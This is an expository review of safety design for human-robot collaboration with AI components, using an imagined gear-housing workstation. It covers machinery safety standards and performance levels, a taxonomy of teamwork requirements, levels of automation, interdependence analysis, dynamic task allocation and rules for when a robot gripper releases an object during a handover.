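# Safe human-robot collaboration with AI: design frameworks and how they are tested

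## Human-robot collaboration, its AI components and the basic safety terms

Human-robot collaboration is work in which a person and a running robot share a space and, in its closest form, a task. For most of the history of industrial robots, a fence kept the two apart. Removing the fence lets a company combine the robot's strength and repeatability with the worker's dexterity and judgement, but it also removes the simplest protection. *A conceptual framework to evaluate human-robot collaboration* (Gervasi, Mastrogiacomo and Franceschini, 2020) traces the collaborative robot, or cobot, to a 1996 paper by Colgate and colleagues, who meant a device that handles objects together with a human operator. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots at work, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work.

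Engineers used to write out every robot movement in advance. Many robot systems now contain AI components, which are software parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. These components detect the person, predict the person's next movement or choose the robot's next action. Designers therefore have to protect people from a strong machine whose behaviour nobody has written down in full.

### Degrees of shared work

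Researchers classify shared work by how closely the person's and the robot's movements overlap. Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues, in *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish five types. In the first, the robot works alone in a fenced cell. In coexistence, there is no fence, but the person and robot keep to separate workspaces and do unrelated jobs. In synchronized interaction, they use the same workspace at different times, for instance when a robot lays out parts that a person then assembles. In cooperative interaction, they share the workspace at the same time but work on different sub-tasks. In collaborative interaction, they work on the same component at the same time.

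Three steps in human-robot collaboration matter most for safety, because each removes something that kept the person away from the moving arm. Coexistence removes the fence, taking turns removes the distance, and working on one part together removes the difference in timing. EU-OSHA notes that the person and robot get in each other's way most often when both are reaching for the same object.

Sources use the vocabulary of human-robot collaboration inconsistently. EU-OSHA, following Onnasch and colleagues, counts a worker passing a mail-delivery robot in a hallway as coexistence, even though the two share a space. Manjunath and colleagues use coexistence to mean separate workspaces. If a project document uses only the word "coexistence", a safety engineer can't tell whether the robot's path crosses the worker's, which is what they most need to know.

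Most installations involve little direct collaboration. EU-OSHA, citing the International Federation of Robotics, reports that a large share of the cobots in use work beside people who do their own tasks independently or in sequence. Everyday experience with cobots therefore comes mostly from coexistence and turn-taking, and it applies only partly to a robot that hands someone a heavy part.

### The gear-housing station

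At an imaginary workstation, a robot arm picks a cast-metal gear housing from a rack, carries it to a bench and holds it out to a worker, who takes it and fits the bearings and shafts. A camera system with machine-learning software detects the worker and predicts where the reaching hand will be a moment later, so that the arm can meet it. A planner built on a language model (a neural network trained on text) receives the work order and the state of the station in words and lists the steps in order: fetch a housing, present it, wait, fetch the cover. A conventional controller turns each step into motion.

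One work cycle includes every degree of shared work. While the arm is at the rack, it and the assembler coexist. When it clears away an empty tray after she has stepped back, they take turns. During the handover, they work together directly, both holding the same piece of metal.

Using an arm sold as a collaborative robot, with rounded surfaces and a built-in force limit, does not make the station safe, because the housing has edges and the arm can press a hand against the bench. The current edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, reflects this. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British publication of the standard's second part, explains in its introduction that the term "collaborative robot" has been dropped because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. The application includes the robot, its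 gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. It counts as collaborative when the operator and the robot application are inside the same safeguarded space during at least one part of the robot's sequence.

The drafters compare a hot metal bolt, which is a small payload that can hurt someone, with a box of paper tissues, which is larger but harmless. A robot approved for handling the tissues may be unfit to handle the bolt, even though the robot itself has not changed. Manjunath and colleagues similarly point out that certifying a cobot's hardware does not cover the hazards that arise when the cobot is used in a particular workplace with particular people. The industry still uses the word "cobot", which is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean that a robot has been found safe.

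### Where AI enters and how it fails

Fixed programs often contain errors, but they produce the same movement from the same inputs, and a reviewer can find the line that causes the problem. According to EU-OSHA, some cobots run on complex deterministic programming, while others increasingly use machine learning and computer vision. Gervasi and colleagues, following Beer and colleagues, describe a robot's autonomy by its ability to sense, plan and act. Learned components are now used for all three.

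Person detection is part of sensing. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, trips when anything interrupts a beam, whereas a learned detector recognizes people by their resemblance to its training images. It may miss the assembler if she bends down so that the housing hides her upper body, or if she wears a kind of reflective apron that appears in no training image. Manjunath and colleagues list wrong object detection, wrong pose estimates and wrong distances as consequences of sensor failure, but with learned detection the same errors can occur when no sensor has failed.

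Movement prediction relies on detection and adds errors of its own. The software uses the latest part of the worker's arm motion to estimate where the reach will end. This can work well for ordinary reaches, but it may fail when a worker suddenly changes direction, such as when she reaches towards the housing and then pulls her hand back to catch a rolling bearing. People also move differently once they are used to a machine, so a predictor may become less accurate over several months even if nobody changes it.

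The language-model planner fails in another way, by returning a plausible list of steps with a wrong one in it. The plan might have the robot present the next housing while the assembler still has both hands inside the last one, or it might leave out the check that the gripper has closed. Rewording the work order can also change the sequence. The planner doesn't move the motors itself, but its mistakes become dangerous if the controller carries out the plan without separately checking whether a person is in the way.

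A learned control policy replaces more of the chain with a network that maps camera images and joint positions directly to motor commands. An engineer may then have no list of steps to review and no planned path to compare with a limit. The gear-housing station does not use such a policy, which makes it much easier to analyse. Even so, retraining its detector or replacing its language model can change its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to affect, whereas an edit to a fixed program at least leaves a visible record.

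### Hazard, risk, safety function and performance level

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The closing gap between the housing and the bench is a hazard even when the room is empty, but the risk depends on who puts a hand there, how often, and how badly it could be injured. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, divides the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Collisions are not the only source of harm. EU-OSHA's list of risks includes awkward postures, stress, isolation, and too much trust in the machine, which makes workers less vigilant.

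A safety function is a function whose failure immediately raises the risk. At the station, one such function could be to stop the moving arm when a hand comes too close. The function consists of a chain from the sensor through the logic to the parts that cut or brake the drive. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an article on the standard for safety-related control systems, lists what designers must now specify for each function, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time and the required performance level.

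Whether the learned camera software is part of the safety function depends on which device triggers the robot's stop. If the camera triggers it, the software is part of that function, and missing a hand is a safety failure. If a separate laser scanner triggers it, the stop still works even when the camera misses a hand.

A performance level (PL) grades how reliably the control system carries out a safety function, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, which IFA tabulates. The last column converts the range into years of continuous running.

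| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

PL d, the level that matters most for robots, means between one in ten million and one in a million dangerous failures per hour. This rate describes many machines together, so it doesn't mean that a single controller will last for centuries. A thousand stations that each ran 4,000 hours a year would together produce between 0.4 and 4 dangerous failures of the function annually. A dangerous failure removes the protection, but an injury also requires someone to be in the wrong place before the fault is discovered.

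A designer can find the level a function needs by asking whether the injury would normally heal, whether the person is exposed often or for long, and whether the person could get out of the way. IFA defines frequent or long exposure as more than once every fifteen minutes or more than a twentieth of the operating time. The worst answer to all three questions leads to PL e, as for the blade of a paper-cutting guillotine. An assembler who takes a housing every two minutes is exposed often, but whether her injury would heal depends on the weight, speed and edges of the housing, and two competent engineers may disagree. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) acknowledges in its introduction to the current standard that any method of estimating risk will give varying results because the criteria are subjective. A good accident record on comparable machines can justify a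 level one step lower.

For robot applications, the standard supplies default levels, which leaves less room for such disagreement. IBF Solutions, a firm that publishes on machinery safety, lists PL d for the protective stop, the enabling function and the limit on reduced speed, which may be at most 250 mm per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c. The lower level makes sense because a person has to press the emergency stop, and IFA classes it as a complementary measure for cases in which the guards or protective devices have failed or someone has defeated them.

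The failure rate covers random faults, such as a relay that sticks or a processor that fails. Faults present since the design stage, including software errors, have no such rate, and designers have to counter them through how they specify, write and test the system. A detector's failure to notice reflective aprons resembles a design fault, so a PL d figure calculated for the camera's electronics does not include how often the network misses a person. According to DGUV, the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

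### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer is responsible for the robot arm. The first part of the robot standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as partly completed machinery and covers its design, its built-in safety functions and the information that must come with it. In the European Union, the manufacturer must also comply with the Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation replaces from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA.

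The integrator turns the arm into an application. It chooses the gripper, lays out the bench, connects the camera system and the planner, and must show that the application is safe for its intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. At the gear-housing station, the integrator makes most of the hard decisions, because neither the arm's manufacturer nor the language model's supplier knows that a metal housing will pass over a bench towards a person's hands.

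The employer runs the station. EU-OSHA expects employers to assess the risks before a cobot arrives, consult workers early, decide who may program and maintain it, train people, and review incidents and near misses. The American version of the standard has a third part for these users of robot cells, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A factory that buys an arm and sets it up itself is both integrator and employer, and has the duties of both. BSI's text expressly allows for users who also hold other roles.

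The operator works within limits the others have set. She follows the trained procedure and stops the robot when something looks wrong. After a stop, she restarts it deliberately from outside the shared space. The employer's review of near misses also depends on her reporting them. However, her attention is a poor substitute for a safety function, because people tend to stop watching a robot that has behaved well for months.

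### The kinds of evidence

Project teams usually gather evidence in the order below, starting with methods that cost little and put nobody at risk. They return to earlier steps when a test reveals a new hazard. They can also use accident records from similar stations in the first analysis.

| Evidence | What the team does | A question for the gear-housing station |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis on paper | Lists hazards and judges each risk | Where could the housing trap a hand? |
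| Formal verification | Proves that a model of the system obeys a stated rule | Can the gripper open before the assembler has hold of the housing? |
| Simulation | Runs the robot against a digital human model, a simulated worker | How often does a reach cross the arm's path? |
| Contact measurement | Lets the real arm strike or press an instrument | How hard does the housing press a hand against the bench? |
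| Experiments with people | Observes participants at work under controlled conditions | Do assemblers reach when and where the software predicts? |
| Trials in test facilities | Runs the complete station in a realistic setting | Does detection hold up in changing light and work clothing? |
| Accident records and experience from use | Collects reports from stations in operation | Which injuries did nobody foresee? |

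## Roles and authority in human-robot teams

The manufacturer, the integrator and the employer have to make the gear-housing station safe, but their duties don't specify how the assembler and the robot should interact while a housing is in the air. For every step of the work, a design framework has to specify who acts, who decides, who monitors, who may override, and how both the person and the robot get this information at that moment.

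Human-robot teams often divide acting, deciding, monitoring and stopping among different parties. For example, when a robot presents a housing to an assembler, the arm carries out the motion, but a language-model planner selected the housing as the next part. The assembler watches the arm while a camera system tracks her hands. She can stop the motion with a button, and the safety controller can stop it without her approval.

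Knowing whose turn it is to act matters most when something unusual happens. If the robot arm halts halfway to the bench with a housing in its gripper, an assembler who thinks it has finished will reach out and pull the housing, but if she thinks it is waiting for her to move away, she will step back. The arm looks the same in both cases, so she needs some other sign of whether it has finished or is waiting.

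### The 2026 taxonomy of teamwork requirements

Engineers write such answers down as requirements, single statements of what a system shall do. Requirements for teamwork are scattered across standards for spaceflight, aviation and industrial robots. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NASA Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, collects and sorts them. The team read 42 of 72 candidate sources in full and kept 14. Two researchers extracted requirements separately and initially agreed on 87%. The final set has 361 requirements, all about coordinated roles, shared responsibility or distributed decisions.

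They began with the categories in NASA's human-system standard, then widened or split them until every requirement fit into one. Of the resulting 21 subcategories, 14 have a counterpart in that standard and 7 are new. The table's last two columns give the totals for this first set and for a second set that the team used as a test.

| Category | Subcategories, with requirements in the first set | First set | Second set |
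|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | System status visibility 35, robot mode change notification 10, robot data availability 6, human status visibility 5 | 56 | 70 |
| Control and coordination | Range of control 23, robot system configuration 14, responsibility delineation 13, multi-agent coordination 5, system initiation 4 | 59 | 62 |
| Communication and decision support | Decision support 49, interface design 25, decision transparency 23, decision aid limitation 3 | 100 | 131 |
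| Safety and risk mitigation | Robot safe mode 18, environmental factors 11, failure recovery 11, override and shut-down 11, safety state preservation 10 | 61 | 60 |
| Team performance monitoring | Human performance monitoring 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Team capabilities and authority | System capabilities 64, human operational constraints 12 | 76 | 104 |
| Total | | 361 | 448 |

The "control and coordination" category covers authority that shifts during operation, such as who fetches the next cover, while "team capabilities and authority" covers the fixed limits on those shifts. Mavridou and colleagues describe human override as part of team capabilities and authority but list the eleven override requirements under safety, so anyone using the taxonomy as a checklist needs to check both categories.

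The team also marked each subcategory as human-led, robot-led or shared, and many have more than one label. Four are only human-led, including restarting the system and setting its degree of automation. Seven are only robot-led, including showing the robot's status, announcing a change of mode and entering a safe mode. Another seven have all three labels. Roughly, the robot informs and protects the person, who starts, configures and overrides the system.

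Failure handling mixes all three. The robot detects the fault and makes itself safe, the person usually chooses the response, and both carry it out. If a housing slips in the gripper, the controller stops the arm and the assembler decides whether to support the part or call maintenance. She can choose well only if the robot reports the type and severity of the fault, which a generic error light doesn't show.

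Mavridou and colleagues checked the taxonomy by interviewing five experts (two academics, two engineers from large robotics companies and one specialist from a space agency), who found it coherent and practical but asked for refinements. To check it further, they gathered 823 candidate statements from 19 other sources in six fields, from healthcare to defence, and kept 448. Of these, 412 (92%) fitted an existing subcategory. The other 36 fitted only a main category. Of those 36, 21 concerned the robot's social presentation and keeping users engaged, 9 concerned explainability and acceptance, and 6 concerned monitoring the robot's own performance.

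The main categories have similar shares in both sets, which the researchers take as a sign that the categories reflect the structure of the field. The requirements within the categories changed more than those shares suggest. In the largest category, decision support fell from 49 requirements to 22, while interface design rose from 25 to 64. The categories are evidently broad enough to cover most teamwork requirements, but a specification could include an entry for every category and still be poor.

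### What the requirements leave out

Thirty-five of the first 361 requirements concern showing the robot's state to the person. Only five concern what the robot should learn about the person's state and priorities, and nine concern monitoring the person's performance. All five experts thought such monitoring essential but difficult. A camera system can detect that the assembler's hand is 20 cm from the housing, but not whether she is ready to take the weight. Long, monotonous work also lowers alertness, so a good requirement would have to cover boredom as well as overload.

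Few requirements cover failures, restarts or overrides either. The second set contains one requirement on failure recovery, three on restarting and four on override. Of its 164 manufacturing requirements, 39 concern workspace layout, one concerns override and none concerns failure recovery. Mavridou and colleagues call this a genuine gap in specification. It may partly reflect their choice of sources, because nine of the 19 were papers from one research conference, whose authors may leave such matters to the machinery standards. The first set drew more heavily on standards and had eleven requirements on failure recovery and eleven on override.

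For a station with a language-model planner, the most worrying gap is in the subcategory on the limits of decision aids, which covers requirements that an aid alert the operator when a problem is beyond it. The first set has three such requirements and the second has none. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that large pretrained models often give overconfident answers in ambiguous situations instead of asking for clarification.

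### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of people operating underwater vehicles remotely, introduced a ten-level scale for dividing authority between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if they ask, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts without regard to them. Mavridou and colleagues match human-led work to levels 1 to 4, shared work to levels 5 and 6, and robot-led work to levels 7 to 10.

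At the gear-housing station, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when the assembler is distracted. At level 5, the planner proposes the next housing and the arm waits for her to press a button, so the work stalls if she is distracted. At level 6, the arm moves after a few seconds unless she objects, so it may move when she isn't paying attention.

A single automation rating is too coarse for a whole station, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The station would score high on tracking the assembler's hands and predicting her reach, perhaps 5 on choosing the next part, and 1 on fitting the bearings.

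The scale still describes one decision passing between two parties, and none of its levels fits a person and a robot holding the same piece of metal. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models like this one may describe operators of complex systems badly, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. Moving up the scale also changes the person's job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which automation left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do.

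### Interdependence analysis

In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed a different method, coactive design, which starts from what each party needs from the other. *Physical AI* (2026) summarizes the underlying distinction between taskwork, which each party does alone, and the teamwork needed to manage their dependence on each other.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines dependence formally. Every action has preconditions, pre(a), and makes certain facts true, add(a). Two actions by different agents are interdependent if add(a₁) ⊆ pre(a₂), meaning the later action needs everything the earlier one makes true. For example, the robot's action "hold the housing at the bench" makes "housing within reach" true, and the assembler's action "grasp the housing" needs that fact. Constructive interdependence excludes loops by definition, so passing a housing back and forth unchanged doesn't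 count as cooperation.

Coactive design sets three conditions for managing the dependencies between humans and robots. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) defines these conditions for both sides. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's status, predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them, and directability means each can influence what the other does. Designers identify the dependencies, choose which to support and build them in, then evaluate the change and start again. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that Team IHMC used this process to design its operator interface for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots.

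The main tool is a colour-coded chart. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) contains one for an operator and a humanoid robot opening a door. Green marks something that generally works well, yellow something less than fully reliable, orange something too weak for the steps that depend on it, and red something missing or never working. An analyst might fill in the gear-housing chart like this:

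| Step | Who performs it, and how well | What the other side must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next part | Planner, yellow: sometimes picks a wrong step | Assembler sees the choice in time to change it |
| Carry the housing to the bench | Arm, green | Assembler keeps clear, so she must know the path |
| Take hold of the housing | Assembler, green | Arm keeps still |
| Let go of the housing | Gripper, orange: can't tell a firm grip from a touch | Assembler signals that she has the weight |
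| Fit the bearings | Assembler, green | Robot holds off the next housing |

The orange entry marks the release as the point where the rules for transferring objects and control must apply. A list of who does what would have shown only "gripper" in that row. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025) makes the related point that designers must build coordination into the robot, because otherwise the person has to do all of that work.

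The colours are still judgements, and adding them up can mislead. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) scores them from 3 for green to 0 for red and gives each team member a total. A robot that is excellent at four steps but cannot do an essential fifth, such as letting go of an object, would still score 12 out of 15. *A Design Trajectory Map* also criticises coactive design for lacking robustness and security considerations, so designers need to use it alongside failure analysis.

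### Software that reassigns tasks during work

Both methods divide the work before the shift begins. Traditionally that division followed Fitts' list, an inventory of what people and machines each do better. People got the work that needs judgement, and robots got the repetitive or dangerous work. Lagomarsino and colleagues review systems that instead reassign tasks during the work. Some score the worker's posture and pass tasks to the robot when the strain exceeds a limit. Others respond to estimated mental load, falling trust or delays. Lagomarsino and colleagues warn that too much robot authority can leave the worker "out-of-the-loop" and that too little support can overload them.

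Giving each task to the better-suited partner doesn't guarantee a better result. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 results from 106 experiments, in which human-AI combinations on average did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Losses were most likely in decision tasks, which differ from most station tasks, but the finding is still a reason to test the team together as well as each partner separately.

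*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns tasks only to the robot and leaves the person free to do what she likes. The software multiplies several factors to get each task's cost, and the robot takes the task with the lowest cost above zero. One factor is 0 if the robot can't do the task, an earlier step is missing, or the task conflicts with what the person is handling. A language model turns spoken wishes into a second factor: 0.01 if the person wants the robot to do the task, 100 if she wants to do it herself, and 1 otherwise. A third factor, between 0 and 1, is higher for objects closer to her hand.

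Suppose the assembler says she will get the cover herself and then puts her hand on the empty tray. With illustrative distances, the costs would be:

| Task | Allowed now | Her wish | Nearness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cover | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Fetch the next housing | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clear the tray | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot fetches the housing. Because the system multiplies the language model's score for each task by 1 if the task is permitted and by 0 if it is forbidden, the model can reorder the permitted tasks but cannot unlock a forbidden one. This safeguard depends on the camera system. If the software misses the worker's hand on the tray, the factor becomes 1 and the forbidden task is permitted.

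Merlo and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a screen assigned tasks to both the person and the robot. Fourteen students and staff members assembled two figures from 14 flat Tangram pieces under each condition. When participants were free to choose, they found the robot's choices clearer and more predictable, felt less frustrated, finished faster and waited less. Nearly all said that the screen had forced them to place particular pieces. One participant preferred being assigned tasks and trusted the robot to optimize the work, despite not understanding how it did so.

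Part of the time saved comes from the experimental set-up, because the robot's pace fixed how long the task took in the comparison condition. Tracking so many pieces also made the camera software too slow, so the experimenter recognized what participants were doing instead. The experiment therefore supports leaving people free to choose, but it provides little evidence on whether a learned system can keep up with them.

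The software's rule for correcting misplaced parts needs particular care. When the person misplaces a part, the rule applies a factor of 0.001, which moves the correction to the front of the robot's queue, where lower values come first. If she has asked to do that task herself, her request raises the factor only to 0.1, so the correction still ranks ahead of unclaimed tasks, which have a factor of 1. In a pilot run, the robot picked up a misplaced piece and placed it correctly. At the station, the same rule could send the arm back to a housing while the assembler's fingers are returning to it.

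### Fixed or negotiated authority

The experts Mavridou and colleagues interviewed objected to the assumption, behind many of the requirements, that control flows from person to robot. They said that when there is an error, uncertainty or time pressure, the robot sometimes has to guide the person or briefly take over. On this view, authority should shift between person and robot as the situation changes, because a division fixed in advance will sometimes leave control with whichever of them knows less.

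Defenders of fixed authority worry about what happens when control passes between human and robot. Mavridou and colleagues, citing earlier work on delegation, report that ambiguity over who is in charge of a shared task contributes to coordination failures and safety incidents. A fixed rule is also easier to teach and to check. In *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022), a humanoid that has fallen clears its internal state and waits for a person to set a new goal. A robot that acted on its operator's inferred wishes might correctly infer that she wanted it to continue, but start walking while she was still helping it up.

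Some designs restrict how authority can move between the person and the robot. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) calculates when control should switch between a person and an autonomous system, and the person can override the system at any time. It assumes that only one of them has control at a time, so it doesn't apply when both are holding the same housing. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), control of a wearable robotic hand passes in a known order. The hand closes around an object by itself, announces "grasped" through a headset, and then leaves control to the wearer, who can shake her head to open it.

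People also care more about some kinds of authority than others. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), participants shared a physical task with a robot. Giving up control of the tool's position reduced their sense of autonomy much more than giving up control of its force, and they were most frustrated when the robot controlled the position and they controlled the force. In *A Unified Architecture for Dynamic Role Allocation and Collaborative Task Planning* (2023), workers can reject an assigned action and pass it to the robot. Merlo and colleagues object that this still leaves workers without the initiative, and that repeated requests for confirmation interrupt the work.

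Designers can resolve much of the dispute by assigning authority separately for each kind of decision. The assembler and the planner can negotiate which part comes next, because a bad choice there usually wastes only seconds. Either should be able to stop the arm without negotiation, and neither should be able to cancel the other's stop. Only a person outside the shared space should be able to restart the arm, through a deliberate action. The word "override" does not distinguish between these decisions. One requirement in the taxonomy lets the operator override the automation and take partial or full manual control. If it applied to a protective stop without further conditions, an impatient assembler could drive the arm towards her other hand.

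A protective stop already lets the robot override the operator, and few people object to it. It is harder to decide whether the robot should also be allowed to move against the operator's wishes, for instance by pulling a housing away before it traps a hand. That movement could prevent an injury, or cause one if the software has the wrong position for the operator's fingers. As long as specifications set so few requirements for the information a robot must have about the person, a fixed ban on such movements is the better rule for this station.

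### The robot as a teammate

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports that supporters of the word "teammate" value the questions it raises. They argue that research on human teams, for example on members' mental models of each other, helps designers work out what a machine needs to represent. Some prefer teams of people and animals as the model, since a working animal contributes a great deal without imitating a human. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) describes a similar call by Johnson and Vera for machines with "teaming intelligence", whose skill at interaction grows along with their other abilities.

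Critics reply that the word covers too much. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers and found five distinct types of team. The papers offered no clear test for when an AI is a teammate rather than a tool. Teams also differ in who leads them: a manager outside the team, one designated member, members in rotation, or several at once. Calling the robot a teammate therefore doesn't tell the assembler who leads her team.

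Having an AI on a team may also affect whom people blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a harmful mistake by a two-member bank-lending team. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second person. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which accounted for the difference. The result held even when participants had to imagine themselves as the human member and had no reason to think they had caused the mistake.

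These were imagined office scenarios, and both versions described a team, so the studies can't show that the word "teammate" puts more blame on the person than "tool" would. But some people also seemed to blame themselves in a physical task. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), participants gave instructions to "Laundrobot", which made deliberate mistakes, and some apologized to it and doubted their own instructions.

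An assembler who blames herself for the planner's error may not report it, and the employer then has no record of the near miss. The language of teamwork is useful for analysing the handover, where each side depends on the other, but it should not be used in the document that assigns responsibility. If the planner presents a housing while the assembler's hands are still inside the last one, that document should name the integrator who let the plan reach the motors without being checked, and the employer who has to investigate.

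## Rules for handing over objects and control

An object handover passes a physical item between a person and a robot, and a control handover passes authority over the robot's actions. Both fail when one side releases the object or control before the other has taken it. At the gear-housing station, a gripper that opens too soon drops a heavy casting, and a planner that releases control too soon leaves the arm under no one's control.

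### The phases of an object handover

*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) divides an exchange into two phases, before and after the receiver first touches the object. In the first phase, the giver and receiver use speech, gaze and movement to agree on what will be handed over, when and where. In the second, both hold the object until the giver lets go. Rules for a workstation need to divide the exchange into smaller steps, because each step can fail differently.

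| Step | Robot | Assembler | What ends the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Shows that it is offering a housing | Looks up and frees her hands | Both are ready |
| Reach | Brings the housing to the bench and stops | Moves her hands towards it | Her first touch |
| Shared grip | Keeps its full grip | Closes her hands | She has a firm hold |
| Load transfer | Loosens its grip as the weight leaves it | Takes the weight | She carries all of it |
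| Release | Opens the gripper and keeps still | Draws the housing away | The housing is clear of the gripper |

People transfer an object in 300 to 500 milliseconds. Medina, Duvallet and colleagues, in *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*, took that figure from earlier studies and then recorded 25 handovers among three people, using a 560-gram object with a force sensor inside. The giver's grip force fell almost linearly as the receiver took the weight. It is roughly g₀ + kα, where α is the share of the weight the giver still supports, falling from 1 to 0, and k is a constant. The term g₀ is the grip that remains when α reaches 0. Chan and colleagues had found that givers keep some grip for a moment after the weight has gone, and concluded that the giver looks after the object's safety while the receiver sets the pace.

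Human givers also use their eyes. Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018) found in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* that givers started to let go at the moment of contact, and let go faster when the receiver's hand approached faster. According to *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads*, givers release the object later when they cannot see, but wearing a glove that dulls touch makes no difference. In *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), the receiver's grip became stronger than the giver's before either person felt the weight shift. A gripper that relies only on a load sensor therefore gets its signal later than a human giver does. These findings rest on little data, since the systematic review found only four studies that recorded grip forces.

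If the robot releases early, the housing falls on the bench, the assembler's fingers or her feet. If it releases late, she has to pull. Ortenzi and colleagues warn that badly timed forces can drag the person along with the object. Late releases also teach people to tug, and when the gripper opens mid-tug, the housing jerks towards them.

### When the gripper should open

Many robots open the gripper when someone pulls hard enough. The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) released at a pull of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. If nobody pulled that hard within ten seconds of the robot's request to take the object, the gripper opened anyway. This was harmless because the object stayed on the gripper's large base, but a casting held between two fingers would fall.

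A single threshold is also a poor test of whether someone is holding the object. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026), the robot probes the grip instead. Once a hand touches the object, the gripper makes small vertical movements, with targets at most 2 cm away, and a sensor measures the resistance. A hand that only brushes the object from below resists downward movement alone, while a firm grasp resists movement in both directions. The software fits separate straight lines relating force to speed for upward and downward movement, and tracks the uncertainty in each slope. The gripper opens once the software estimates with 99% confidence that the hand could carry half the object's weight and push up or down with 0.5 newtons.

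Twelve blindfolded participants each took ten household objects under this rule and under two simpler ones. Three experts who didn't know which rule was running judged from video whether the person had a firm grip when the robot let go. Probing succeeded in 97.5% of handovers. Opening at any force above 1 newton succeeded in 67.5%, because the robot often let go at the first touch. Opening once the person's hand had taken 80% of the weight succeeded in 65%. Under that rule, the robot dropped light objects early and sometimes never released heavy ones, because people held them without lifting. Li and colleagues let participants take the objects however they liked, so a trained assembler who knows she has to lift would avoid some of those failures.

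Participants nevertheless rated the 1-newton rule slightly more usable than probing (67.9 against 63.5 out of 100) and less demanding. Li and colleagues treat the scores as comparable, but a team that relied on questionnaires could easily have chosen the 1-newton rule, which failed a third of the time. Even a 97.5% success rate is low for repetitive work. An assembler who takes a housing every two minutes makes 240 handovers in eight hours, and six of them would fail at that success rate. She can see, which should help, but a housing is heavier than most household objects.

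In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) used a learned policy to decide when a humanoid robot should release a box held in both hands. They trained the policy, a large network, on demonstrations with eight people. Ten new participants then tested three versions in 300 trials. In half the trials, the robot was supposed to release the box. In the other half, it was supposed to hold on for 30 seconds while participants tapped the box, pushed it the wrong way or gave it short tugs.

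| Version | Correct outcome | Median delay before release | Peak pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch history, arms that yield | 93% | 1.70 s | 4.07 N |
| No touch sensing, arms that yield | 54% | 2.35 s | 4.67 N |
| Touch history, stiff arms | 82% | 2.00 s | 4.74 N |

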